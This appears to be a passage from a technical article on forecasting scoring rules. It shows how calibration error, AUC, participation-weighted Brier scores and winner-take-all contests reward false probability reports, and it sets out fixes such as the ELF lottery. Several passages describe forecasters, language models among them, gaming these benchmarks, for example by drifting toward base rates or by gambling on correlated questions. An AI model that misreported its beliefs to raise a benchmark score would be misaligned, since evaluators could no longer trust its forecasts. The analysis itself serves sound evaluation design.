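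A forecaster can game calibration error even when none of the events are certain. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) studied smooth calibration error, which replaces the bins with weights that change gradually with the report. It proved that over any T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total error grows at least as fast as √T. A strategic forecaster can hold the total to a power of log T, which grows far more slowly.

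### Why no sequential measure is exactly truthful

Haghtalab and colleagues introduced truthful calibration measures, under which no strategy has a lower expected error than reporting the true probabilities. They found that existing calibration measures were far from truthful and offered one that is truthful up to a constant factor. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, then proved that exact truthfulness conflicts with guaranteeing that people who act on the forecasts will have little to regret. Hartline and colleagues found an exactly truthful measure for the case where all the reports are in before any answer is known, but left open whether one could exist for questions answered in sequence.

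Gokul and colleagues proved in August 2026 that it can't, even when the events are independent. (Two manuscripts by Pahan Dewasurendra reached related results independently.) The theorem covers any measure that meets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the expected error of calibrated reports shrinks to zero as the number of questions grows.
- **Soundness:** the expected error of miscalibrated reports stays above some positive number.

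The Brier score escapes the theorem because it isn't complete. A forecaster that correctly gives coin flips 50% scores 0.25 however many there are.

The proof constructs a situation in which lying pays:

1. Take two ways of producing a record of reports and outcomes. In the calibrated record, every report is 50% and a coin decides each outcome. In the miscalibrated record, a coin again decides each outcome, but the report is 50% whenever the answer is "no" and 100% whenever it is "yes". Events given 50% therefore never happen.
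2. With enough questions, a complete and sound measure must give the miscalibrated record the higher expected error.
3. Turn the calibrated record into the miscalibrated one, a question at a time from the start. The expected error ends higher than it began, so it must rise at some question m.
4. The switch at question m matters only if the answer is "yes", when it replaces a report of 50% with 100%. So there is at least one history of earlier reports and answers after which 50% gives a lower expected error than 100%.
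5. Build a set of independent events around that history. Earlier events are coin flips where the history has a report of 50%, and certain where it has 100%. Event m is certain to happen, and all later events are coin flips.
6. Let the forecaster be honest unless that exact history occurs, in which case it reports 50% on event m. The history has some chance of occurring, and the forecaster matches the honest one everywhere else, so its expected error is lower.

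For example, a forecaster might honestly report a 50% chance of "yes" for each of many coin flips, and every flip might come up "no". Its record then looks badly miscalibrated, and it can make the record look better by also reporting 50% for an event it is certain will be a "yes".

Such histories are very rare. Gokul and colleagues show that with T questions, the best strategy gains at least 4 / (T × 2ᵀ) times the difference in expected error between the two records. For 100 questions, this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻³² of the difference. The theorem rules out a perfect measure, but it gives a designer little reason to worry about a nearly perfect one. ECE is a practical problem because the gains from gaming it are much larger, averaging about 0.013 in the example with 300 questions.

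### Measures that are truthful or nearly so

When all the reports are in before any answer is known, Hartline and colleagues' measure uses only two bins, split at a boundary between 0 and 1. For each boundary, the grader adds up report minus outcome in each bin, squares the two sums, adds the squares and divides by T². The score is the average of these results over all possible boundaries.

The measure is truthful because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. An honest forecaster's expected score is therefore Σ p(1 − p) / T² regardless of how its reports fall into bins, so it can't gain by moving reports between bins. The usual squared version of ECE divides by the number of reports in each bin, which favours putting every report into one bin. Hartline and colleagues fix this by giving every bin the same number of reports.

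Both repairs require independent outcomes, but the cardinals' outcomes aren't independent because exactly one of them becomes pope. Whoever wins, a forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% gets a perfect score of zero on the two-bin measure, while the informed forecast always scores above zero. The new measure can therefore still be gamed when outcomes are mutually exclusive.

For questions answered in sequence, Haghtalab and colleagues average smooth calibration error over random subsets of the questions. The forecaster can't tell which earlier misses a subset will include, so it gains little by offsetting them with later forecasts. Qiao and Zhao use the same sampling in a measure that also limits the regret of people who act on the forecasts.

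Gokul and colleagues get much closer to exact truthfulness. They subtract an allowance for sampling error, T^(−α) with α between 0 and ½, from the smooth calibration error and count anything below zero as zero. They then add the average Brier score multiplied by the same small number. For large T, an honest forecaster's expected score exceeds the best achievable one by a factor of at most

1 + exp(−T^(1−2α) / 64)

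The allowance makes the measure insensitive on small benchmarks. With 500 questions and α = ¼, the allowance is 0.21. A forecaster that says 50% about events that happen 70% of the time has an error of about 0.20, so the calibration part of its score would usually be zero.

### AUC and honest ranking

AUC ("area under the curve") measures ranking. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting half. In the papal election, reporting 1% for every cardinal gives an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The informed forecast ranks the winner above 95 cardinals and ties him with four, so its AUC is (95 + 4/2)/99, or about 0.98.

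AUC uses only the order of the reports, so any change that preserves the order leaves AUC the same. The informed forecaster could give the five front-runners 99% each and the others 98%, and its AUC would still be 0.98. AUC therefore cannot be strictly proper for probabilities, though it could still reward an honest ranking.

*Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (Byrne, 2015) uses an example with four events, A to D, to show that ranking events honestly doesn't always maximize expected AUC. There is a 1/2 chance that A and B both happen, a 7/16 chance that only C happens and a 1/16 chance that only D happens. The honest ranking puts A and B tied for first, then C, then D.

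| Ranking | AUC if A and B happen | If only C happens | If only D happens | Expected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, then C, then D (honest) | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.646 |
| C, then A and B, then D | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.688 |

Moving C to the top raises the expected score because AUC divides by the number of pairs made up of one event that happened and one that didn't. When only one event happens, it appears in every pair, so its position determines the whole score.

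Byrne proves that the honest ranking is best if the outcomes are independent, or if the forecaster knows in advance how many events will happen. The papal election meets the second condition. A set of forecasting questions that all depend on the same election or recession may meet neither. In another of Byrne's examples, a forecaster who is unsure which of two models is right can raise its expected AUC from 0.496 to 0.504 by reversing its honest ranking. The gain is small, but the reversed ranking puts every pair of events with different probabilities in the wrong order.

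Counting the correctly ordered pairs, without dividing by the total number of pairs, restores the incentive to rank honestly. On the four events, the honest ranking then has an expected 2.44 correct pairs, compared with 2.31 for the false one.

No such repair works if the forecaster learns each answer before making its next report. It can place each new event above every past event that didn't happen and below every one that did. The new event is then ranked correctly against all the earlier ones whether or not it happens, so the AUC is a perfect 1 even if the forecaster knows nothing about the events it is forecasting. For example, it could start at 50%, move to 25% if that event happens, and keep choosing the midpoint of the remaining gap. It would run out of whole percentages after six or seven questions, but could continue for much longer with decimals.

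### Calibration as a diagnostic

The case for keeping these measures is that they show why a forecaster's score is good or bad. For calibration, the link to the score is exact. Group the questions by report, so that group k has n_k questions, a report of p_k and a share o_k of events that happened, and let ō be the share over all questions. The single-event Brier score then splits into three parts:

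Brier = Σ_k (n_k / T)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ_k (n_k / T)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum is reliability, a squared form of calibration error. The second is resolution, which is larger when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the events. For the cardinals, when a front-runner wins:

| Report | Reliability (lower better) | Resolution (higher better) | Uncertainty | Brier |
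|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The informed forecaster loses 0.0005 in reliability but gains 0.0019 in resolution. The split also exposes the forecaster that offset its coin flips, whose 12 false reports improved reliability by 0.0012 but reduced resolution by 0.0112. Calibration error is therefore useful alongside resolution or a proper score, as long as nobody is rewarded for calibration alone. Paleka and colleagues likewise recommend reporting it with the Brier and log scores. Claims that training has improved a language model's calibration should also come with one of these other measures, since a model can improve its calibration by moving its forecasts toward the base rate.

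Foster and Hart (2025), in *Proper Calibeating*, extend the split to every proper scoring rule. They combine uncertainty and resolution into one "refinement" score, the best score possible for someone who must give a single report to each group. They also prove that a forecaster whose calibration error under the Brier score shrinks to zero is calibrated under every other bounded proper rule. (The log score is unbounded, so the result doesn't cover it.)

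Foster and Vohra also showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever happens. Foster and Hart's "calibeating" uses this to improve on an existing forecaster, by achieving a Brier score at least as good as that forecaster's refinement score. The simplest method replaces the existing forecaster's report on a new question with the fraction of past questions with the same report on which the event happened. If that forecaster uses only eleven values, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, the method's Brier score after 10,000 questions is within 0.009 of the refinement score.

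Refinement is harder to compare than calibration, because the answer can depend on the scoring rule. In one of Foster and Hart's examples, two forecasters answer the same ten questions and both are perfectly calibrated:

| Reports | Brier (lower better) | Spherical loss (lower better) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on five questions, 80% on five | 0.160 | 0.1754 |
| 50% on six, 0% on two, 100% on two | 0.150 | 0.1757 |

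The forecaster that gives some answers with certainty wins under the Brier score but narrowly loses under the spherical rule. A forecaster calibeats another under every bounded proper rule at once if it is calibrated on each group of events that received the same pair of reports from the two forecasters. The forecaster in the second row does not meet this condition, because none of the events that it gave 50% and the other gave 20% happened.

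## How do contests and leaderboards change the best report?

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster can maximize its expected score on a single question only by reporting its true probability. Platforms average these scores over time and across questions, compare them with other forecasters' scores, rank forecasters, and often pay only those at the top. Each of these steps can reward reporting a probability the forecaster doesn't believe, even when every question is scored with the Brier or log rule.

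### Scores averaged over time

Many platforms keep a question open for months and let forecasters update. In 2021 the public site Good Judgment Open used a participation-weighted Brier score, which multiplied a forecaster's average Brier score over the time it had an active forecast by the share of the question's open period during which it had one. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove that this score is improper because some questions can close early.

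In one of their examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's scheduled life and no chance after that. If it happens, the question closes, and the first-half forecast is the forecaster's whole record. If it doesn't, the first-half forecast is only half the record, and the second half adds no penalty because the forecaster correctly reports 0%. The expected penalty for reporting x in the first half is

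0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4 × ½x²

The honest report of 60% gives a penalty of 0.168, while the best report, 75%, gives 0.150. Sempere and Lawsen call this a 12% improvement, but they divide by the lower figure; relative to the honest score, it is 11%. Under the ordinary Brier score, moving from 60% to 75% would have worsened the penalty from 0.240 to 0.263.

This is outcome weighting again. The early forecast counts twice as much if the answer is "yes", so the forecaster does best to double its honest odds, from 3:2 to 3:1. The multiplier grows as the early period shrinks. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a one-year question and can't happen later, the multiplier is 26 and the best report is 74%. For a 1% chance on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but their calculation enters 1% as 1.)

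Questions about whether a leader will leave office or two countries will sign a deal are often of this kind. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's early probabilities looked too high in the way the rule rewards. They don't think the forecasters did this deliberately. People who learn from a flawed score can start reporting probabilities that are too high without working out the formula.

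The rule can also reward "extremizing", which means pushing a crowd's average towards 0% or 100%. In a five-day example, extremizing improved the participation-weighted score from 0.193 to 0.182 but worsened a proper version of it from 0.154 to 0.160. Some published evidence for extremizing may therefore be partly due to the scoring rule, though Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect is small. Good Judgment told them it already knew about the flaw and used a proper rule on its in-house platform for superforecasters.

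The fix is to divide the total score by the question's scheduled length, even if the question closes early. Each day then works like a separate question with a fixed weight. Metaculus does this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero and including it in the average. The drawback is that a forecaster who was right about an event that came early gets a surprisingly small score, and Metaculus answers complaints about this in its FAQ.

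### Skipped questions

Suppose a leaderboard averages scores over only the questions that a forecaster answered. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should then skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if it knows that probability exactly, because an honest answer has an expected penalty above 0.16. Sempere and Lawsen show that any report between 40% and 60% would worsen this average whatever the outcome. Honesty is still best on the questions the forecaster answers, but its average now depends partly on which questions it chose.

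A platform can remove the incentive to skip questions by scoring a missing answer as if it were some fixed report. An honest answer then does at least as well in expectation as skipping. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, fills gaps with 50% and requires models to cover 95% of the questions. A 50% report always receives a penalty of 0.25, and the expected penalty for an honest report is never higher than that.

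### Scores relative to a baseline or to other forecasters

Raw scores depend heavily on how hard the questions were, so platforms often compare them with the score of a reference forecast. Subtracting the reference's score keeps honest reporting the best strategy, but dividing by it can reward a false probability, as with the skill scores mentioned earlier. Suppose the reference forecast is 20% and the platform divides the forecaster's Brier score on each question by the reference's. The reference's score is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so the forecaster's errors count sixteen times as much when it doesn't. A forecaster who also believes the chance is 20% gets the best expected score by reporting about 1.5%. Dividing the forecaster's total score over many questions by the reference's total distorts reports much less, because no single outcome changes the denominator much.

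Metaculus calculates its peer score by subtracting the average log score of everyone else on the question from the forecaster's own log score, then multiplying by 100. The same reasoning applies to scores that measure an edge over a betting market. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a companion paper by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov proves one such measure, the Alpha Score, strictly proper. If all the forecasters answer the same questions, though, subtracting the market's score shifts everyone's score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking.

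Relative scores change which questions are worth answering. If the platform averages them, a forecaster who wants a high average should skip questions on which the crowd is confident. Someone who knows that an event can't happen, when the crowd says 5%, gains only 0.0025 in Brier score over the crowd. If their usual gain is 0.05, answering this question honestly lowers their average.

If a platform adds up forecasters' scores relative to the average forecaster, they can gain by copying the crowd. Suppose three forecasters report 20%, 50% and 80%. Their average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.31 whether or not the event happens. A newcomer who copies their mean of 50% scores 0.25, beating the average by 0.06 without knowing anything about the question. Metaculus gives zero for a skipped question, so this incentive applies there, and many of its tournament questions hide the crowd's forecast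 for an initial period to limit copying.

Relative scores also discourage forecasters from sharing information. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. They add that a forecaster could make bad forecasts from puppet accounts to look better by comparison. The honest report is still the best in all these cases, but the platform gets less from its forecasters than it could.

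### What ForecastBench, Metaculus and Prophet Arena reward

ForecastBench starts with the Brier score and adjusts it for difficulty. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the leaderboard's official metric since March 2026 is

adjusted Brier = Brier − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

index = 100 × (1 − √(mean adjusted Brier))

with a negative mean counted as zero. An index of 100 is perfect and 50 is what always saying 50% would earn. On questions generated from databases, the benchmark estimates difficulty from the scores of all the forecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets, it uses the squared error of the market price, so a model that copies the price gets the same adjusted score every time. The adjustment leaves the best report alone as long as one model's answers barely move the difficulty estimates.

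Taking the square root of a Brier score can make it improper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the square-root index because few people can say what a Brier score of 0.086 means. They first called it strictly proper because it keeps the order of Brier scores. A reader objected that keeping the order isn't enough, because with one question the index is absolute error, which is improper. Kučinskas and colleagues published a correction on 5 March 2026.

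The flaw nearly vanishes when there are many questions. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% on each of 100 independent questions, the best report under the index is about 70.2%. The index also ranks models in the same order as the mean adjusted Brier score on any given set of results. So it is a reasonable way to display results, but it would be a poor reward for a single forecast or a small batch.

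The difficulty adjustment matters most when comparing models with the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that newer models answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered. The company has an interest in the result, but the objection is right. Without shared questions, an error in the difficulty estimates becomes an error in the measured gap between models and superforecasters.

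Metaculus tournaments rank forecasters by the sum of their peer scores and divide the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. Forecasters with a negative sum get nothing. Squaring the sum can make a risky report more profitable than an honest one. For example, suppose honest reports would give a forecaster a total of 100 for certain, while a gamble would give 200 or −50 with equal chances. The gamble has a lower average total, 75, but it roughly doubles the expected prize if the forecaster is a small part of the field, because the average square is 20,000 (counting −50 as zero) instead of 10,000.

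Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for a large enough number of independent questions. The arithmetic supports this, because the expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance. With N independent questions, the squared mean grows as N² and the variance only as N, so skill soon outweighs luck. If the questions are correlated, the variance can grow as N² too, and the incentive to gamble remains. Metaculus typically gives less weight to questions that it judges to be highly correlated.

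Prophet Arena, which tests models on prediction-market questions, ranks them by average Brier score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) defines the score on each event as the squared error averaged over the possible outcomes. Honest reporting is still the best strategy under this averaging, but scores shrink on questions with many outcomes. Spreading probability evenly over 30 basketball teams scores 0.03, compared with 0.25 for an even split between two outcomes, so a question about which team will win the championship has little effect on the ranking.

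For the betting returns that the site also reports, Li (2025), in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, describes a bettor who trusts the model and has one dollar per event. By default the bettor ignores risk and puts the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest ratio of the model's probability to the market price. A more cautious bettor splits the dollar in proportion to the model's probabilities. Suppose the market prices a home win, a draw and an away win at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model believes 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The expected results, with a winning stake paying out at the market price, are:

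| Bet and measure | Honest report | Report of 100% on the away win |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dollar on the highest ratio, average payoff | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Dollar split by probability, average payoff | $1.08 | $1.50 |
| Dollar split by probability, average log of payoff | 0.04 | −∞ |

The default measure is proper but not strictly proper. It elicits only the forecaster's view of which outcome the market underprices most, so all reports that favour the same bet earn the same payoff. The second measure is improper because its payoff is linear in the probability reported for the winning outcome. The third, the log score minus the log of the market price, is strictly proper. Li's formula averages payoffs, so choosing the cautious bettor on Prophet Arena gives the second measure.

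Betting returns are also noisy. A model that assigns 4% to an outcome the market has priced at 2% may bet its whole dollar on that outcome, even though the bet should lose 96% of the time by its own forecast. Returns can show whether a model has information the market has missed, which the Brier score can't, but ranking models by returns takes far more events.

### Prizes for first place

Suppose only the forecaster with the best total score wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event. One believes the chance is 80%, and the other reports 90%. If the first reports honestly, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it reports 95% instead, its expected Brier score gets worse, but it wins if the event happens, which it thinks has an 80% chance.

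Adding questions weakens the incentive to misreport, but only slowly when there are many forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one forecaster knew the true distributions and 30 others did not. By reporting honestly, that forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting two of the five forecasts raised this to 17.3%. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful group was skilled forecasters who changed their forecast closest to 50% to 0% or 100% at random. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached the top five less often than any other group, including the unskilled.

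Some contestants do choose their forecasts to win prizes. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, modeled both the games and what rivals would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest: "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". That winner also looked for predictions that few competitors were making.

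### When many questions depend on one election

Adding questions doesn't help much if the answers to most of them depend on the same event. For example, a contest might have 100 questions about economic policy, set before an election that either candidate has a 50% chance of winning. Each question has an 80% chance of "yes" if candidate A wins and a 20% chance if B wins, so the honest probability on every question before the election is 50%.

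Nine contestants report 50% throughout. The tenth can join them and share a ten-way tie, or answer as if A were certain to win:

| Report on every question | Brier if A wins | Brier if B wins | Expected Brier (lower better) | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 80% (as if A had won) | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 | about 50% |

The gamble worsens the expected score by more than a third but makes winning five times as likely. A thousand questions would not change this, since they would all still depend on the same election. Paleka and colleagues work through a similar case with biased coins and the log score. They find that the calibrated forecaster never has the best expected score once the hidden event is known, because someone who bet on the right side always does better.

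The same thing can mislead a developer who is only trying to choose a good model. Suppose a benchmark compares ten models, of which four are honest, three happen to lean towards A and three towards B. Whoever wins the election, the top model will show a Brier score of 0.16. Its expected score at the next election is 0.34, worse than the honest models it beat. None of the models has to be trying to win. It is enough that they have different biases and that somebody picks the best result. (Whether models do bet in this way is a separate question, taken up later.)

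Ordinary luck adds to the overestimate. If 20 equally good models each have an independent random error of 0.01 in their measured Brier score, the top scorer will look about 0.019 better than it is. That is larger than the 0.017 gap between superforecasters and the best models on ForecastBench in early 2026.

### When everyone plays to win

The tenth contestant's gamble works partly because the others are honest. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show that when enough contestants have the same information and all play to win, every report in equilibrium is 0% or 100%. On a single event with a 70% chance, about 70% of contestants report 100% and the rest report 0%. The winner is whoever guessed right and won the tie-break. The individual reports are useless as forecasts, but their average is still close to 70%, so an organiser could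 recover a crowd forecast from them.

Contestants who are far ahead have the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a much better forecaster should hedge towards its rivals, and that adding questions doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose the better forecaster knows that each favourite has a 90% chance of winning, while everyone else reports 50% and scores 0.25. If it reports 90%, it wins the contest if fewer than 30% of favourites lose. Reporting 70% worsens its expected score, but it then wins if fewer than 40% lose.

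With 32 questions, the honest expert already wins about 99.9% of the time, so hedging adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to its chance of winning. An expert with any interest in its actual score would not hedge for so little. The organiser's risk is that a forecaster that cares only about winning will shift every report by 20 points to get that tiny gain.

Between these extremes, Monroe and colleagues prove that two contestants will be approximately truthful if they are closely matched and sufficiently unsure of each other's reports and of the outcomes. Roughly, each must think its chance of winning is between 20% and 80%. A contestant's chance of winning then rises almost linearly with its score, so maximising one is nearly the same as maximising the other. The largest misreport on any question shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of questions,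 so halving it takes sixteen times as many questions.

This result applies to two closely matched contestants, but adding questions also separates a better forecaster from a worse one, so the two are no longer closely matched. With more than two contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, which again favours extreme reports. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard during a contest, so that fewer of them know they are far ahead or far behind.

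### Lotteries that keep contestants honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, while a contestant can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some false report must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism). With n contestants it works as follows:

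1. Score every report with a strictly proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 minus the single-event Brier score.
2. Give each contestant a starting chance of 1/n.
3. Add 1/n times the difference between the contestant's score and the average score of the others.
4. Repeat for every question, average each contestant's chances, and draw the winner.

Suppose three contestants report 80%, 60% and 30%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.96, 0.84 and 0.51. The first beats the average of the other two by 0.285, so its chance of winning is ⅓ × 1.285, or 43%. The others have chances of 37% and 20%. The chances always sum to one because the contestants' margins over the average of their rivals sum to zero.

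A contestant's chance of winning is now a fixed amount plus a constant times its own proper score, minus a term it can't influence. It maximises that chance by maximising its expected score, so honesty is strictly best no matter how the questions are correlated. Dividing each score by the total of all scores would not work, because that total depends on the outcome.

The drawback is that the lottery barely favours skill. In a field of ten, a contestant with an expected Brier score of 0.16 against 0.20 for everyone else wins 10.4% of the time. Even a perfect forecaster can't have more than a 2/n chance in a field of n. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no honest contest with one question and two contestants can favour skill more. The method also needs a bounded score, which rules out the log score. The lottery determines only who gets the prize, so if the organiser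 also publishes a ranking, contestants who care more about their reputation than the money will aim for a high rank instead.

A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%. But I-ELF guarantees honesty only if contestants believe the questions are independent. In the election contest, the contestant who bets on A would win 10.9% of the lotteries if A won, against 9.9% for each honest rival. With enough questions, that small edge would be enough to win the prize if A won, so the contestant's chance of first place would rise back towards 50%.

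### Separate test periods and reports of variance

A benchmark that can't use a lottery can still make gambling less likely to succeed. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods, varying both the date from which they forecast and the dates when the questions resolve. Otherwise two sets of questions may depend on the same election. If the election contest ran over two periods with independent elections, a contestant who bet on a winner each time would have the best average only 25% of the time. Over ten periods this falls to about 5%, below the 10% chance from reporting honestly.

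Ten periods are hard to find. Models must be tested on questions that were answered after their training data ends, and Paleka and colleagues show that the gap between that date and a model's release has been shrinking. Some events, such as a pandemic, also affect nearly every question in a period and sometimes questions in the next.

They also suggest borrowing from finance, where investors look at the variance of a fund's returns as well as the mean. For forecasters, the variance has to be measured between periods. If A wins, the gambler's scores on the 100 questions have a mean of 0.16 with a standard error of 0.024, even though the true expected score is 0.34. The standard error reflects luck on individual questions but not luck about the election, which shows up only when periods are compared. A benchmark also should not divide the mean by the spread, as investors often do, because that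 ratio is no longer a sum of proper scores and a forecaster could improve it by misreporting.

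## How should forecasts of shares that sum to one be scored?

A forecast of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) can give either probabilities or shares. For a football match, the numbers are the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. Only one of these can happen, so the three numbers fully describe the forecaster's belief, and the Brier and log scores apply as before. For an election, the numbers are the predicted vote shares of three parties. The election could produce any set of shares, so (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is a single guess, while the forecaster's belief is a probability distribution over all possible sets of shares.

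Statisticians call a set of non-negative shares that sum to one a composition. Examples are the shares of a country's electricity that come from each energy source and the shares of a market held by each product. Two forecasters might both expect (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but one might be unsure of the largest share by about 5 percentage points and the other by 15. An organiser who asks each forecaster for a single composition can't see this difference. The organiser also has to decide which summary of the forecaster's belief to ask for, because each common error measure rewards a different one.

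### What point errors reward

Squared error is the sum of (pⱼ − yⱼ)² over the shares, where pⱼ is the reported share and yⱼ the actual one. Its expected value is the variance of the forecaster's belief plus the squared distance between the report and the mean of that belief. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the mean shares, which always sum to one.

*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (Navas, 2026) shows that the log score also elicits the mean when the outcome is a composition. The score is then Σⱼ yⱼ ln pⱼ, where yⱼ is the observed share and pⱼ the forecast share, and it works even when an observed share is zero. It has the same form as the strictly proper log score for a football match, but here it rewards honest reporting only of the mean, not of the whole distribution.

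Absolute error adds up the gaps between reported and actual shares. Each gap is smallest, on average, when the forecaster reports the median of that share. With two shares, the forecaster can report both medians because they can always sum to one, but the medians of three or more shares may not. Suppose a forecaster thinks three outcomes are equally likely: (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The medians are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 1.4.

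| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Medians (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), not a valid composition | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| Medians divided by 1.4 | 0.533 | 0.109 |
| Mean (0.467, 0.267, 0.267) | 0.533 | 0.107 |
| Any one of the three outcomes | 0.533 | 0.213 |

Among reports that sum to one, the lowest expected absolute error is 0.533. Every weighted average of the three outcomes achieves it, including the mean and each outcome itself, so absolute error can't single out an honest report here. If an organiser accepted reports that don't sum to one, one of those impossible reports would have the lowest expected error.

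Log-ratio errors measure proportional differences. The usual one is the Aitchison distance, named after the statistician John Aitchison. It divides each share by the geometric mean of all the shares, g, takes logarithms, and measures the ordinary straight-line distance between the results:

d(p, y) = √( Σⱼ [ln(pⱼ / g(p)) − ln(yⱼ / g(y))]² )

Navas shows that the best report under squared log-ratio error is the geometric mean of each share, rescaled so that the shares sum to one. This can be far from the ordinary mean when a share might be small. Suppose a small party faces one large rival and has two equally likely results:

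| Small party's possible shares | Mean | Best report under squared log-ratio error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 9% | 5% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% or 9.9% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 0% or 10% | 5% | none, because the logarithm of zero is undefined |

Analysts often replace a zero with a small number, but the best report then depends on that number. In the last row, replacing 0% with 0.1% gives a best report of 1.0%, while replacing it with 0.001% gives 0.1%. Navas analyses an alternative that allows zeros, the squared Fisher–Rao distance, where the distance is 2 arccos Σⱼ √(pⱼyⱼ). Its best report in the last row is 2.6%, which is well defined but still not the mean.

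Whether a forecaster is calibrated also depends on the choice of error. If the small party gets 1% half the time and 9% half the time, a forecaster who always reports 5% is calibrated for the mean but miscalibrated for the log-ratio centre.

Katz and Maierhofer (2025), in *Forecasting the U.S. Renewable-Energy Mix*, predict the monthly shares of seven renewable sources. They score the mean of each model's forecast distribution by unsquared Aitchison distance. The report that minimizes the expected distance is a kind of median in log-ratio terms, so an honest report of the mean can score worse than a different report. Twelve months ahead, their main model had an error of 0.162 and a rival had 0.141. Because of the scoring problem, the rival's lower error is weak evidence that it predicted the mean better.

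If users will multiply the shares by a total, for example to estimate how much wind power to expect, they need the mean, and squared error is the natural choice. Forecasters need to know in advance which error the organiser will use.

### The log density of a whole distribution

To reward an honest account of uncertainty, the organiser has to ask for a distribution over compositions. One convenient family is the Dirichlet distribution, which has a mean share μⱼ for each category and a concentration φ. The standard deviation of share j is √(μⱼ(1 − μⱼ)/(φ + 1)), so a higher φ means a more confident forecast. The log score is the logarithm of the reported density at the outcome:

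ln f(y) = ln Γ(φ) − Σⱼ ln Γ(φμⱼ) + Σⱼ (φμⱼ − 1) ln yⱼ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The two forecasters who both expect (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) might report φ = 100 and φ = 10, which give standard deviations of about 5 and 15 points for the largest party:

| Outcome | Squared error of the mean (both) | Log density, φ = 100 | Log density, φ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0 | 4.51 | 2.14 |
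| (0.35, 0.40, 0.25) | 0.035 | −0.38 | 1.51 |

Squared error never separates the two. The log density favours the confident forecaster if the outcome is close to the mean and the cautious one if it is far away. (A density can exceed one, so its logarithm can be positive.)

The log score is strictly proper for any belief that has a density, Dirichlet or not. If the organiser accepts only Dirichlet parameters, a forecaster whose belief is not Dirichlet gets the best expected score by reporting the Dirichlet distribution closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

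Zeros and rounding both cause trouble. If a party gets no votes, the Dirichlet density at the outcome is usually either zero or infinite, so the forecast needs a separate probability for a zero share. If officials publish shares to the nearest tenth of a point, a forecaster free to report any density can put narrow spikes on the published values and raise its score without limit. Scoring the probability of the whole rounding interval removes that incentive. (Shares from a small sample are better scored as counts, the subject of the next section.)

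### The energy score

The energy score needs no density, only draws from the forecast distribution. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the report F, the score, for which lower is better, is

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β

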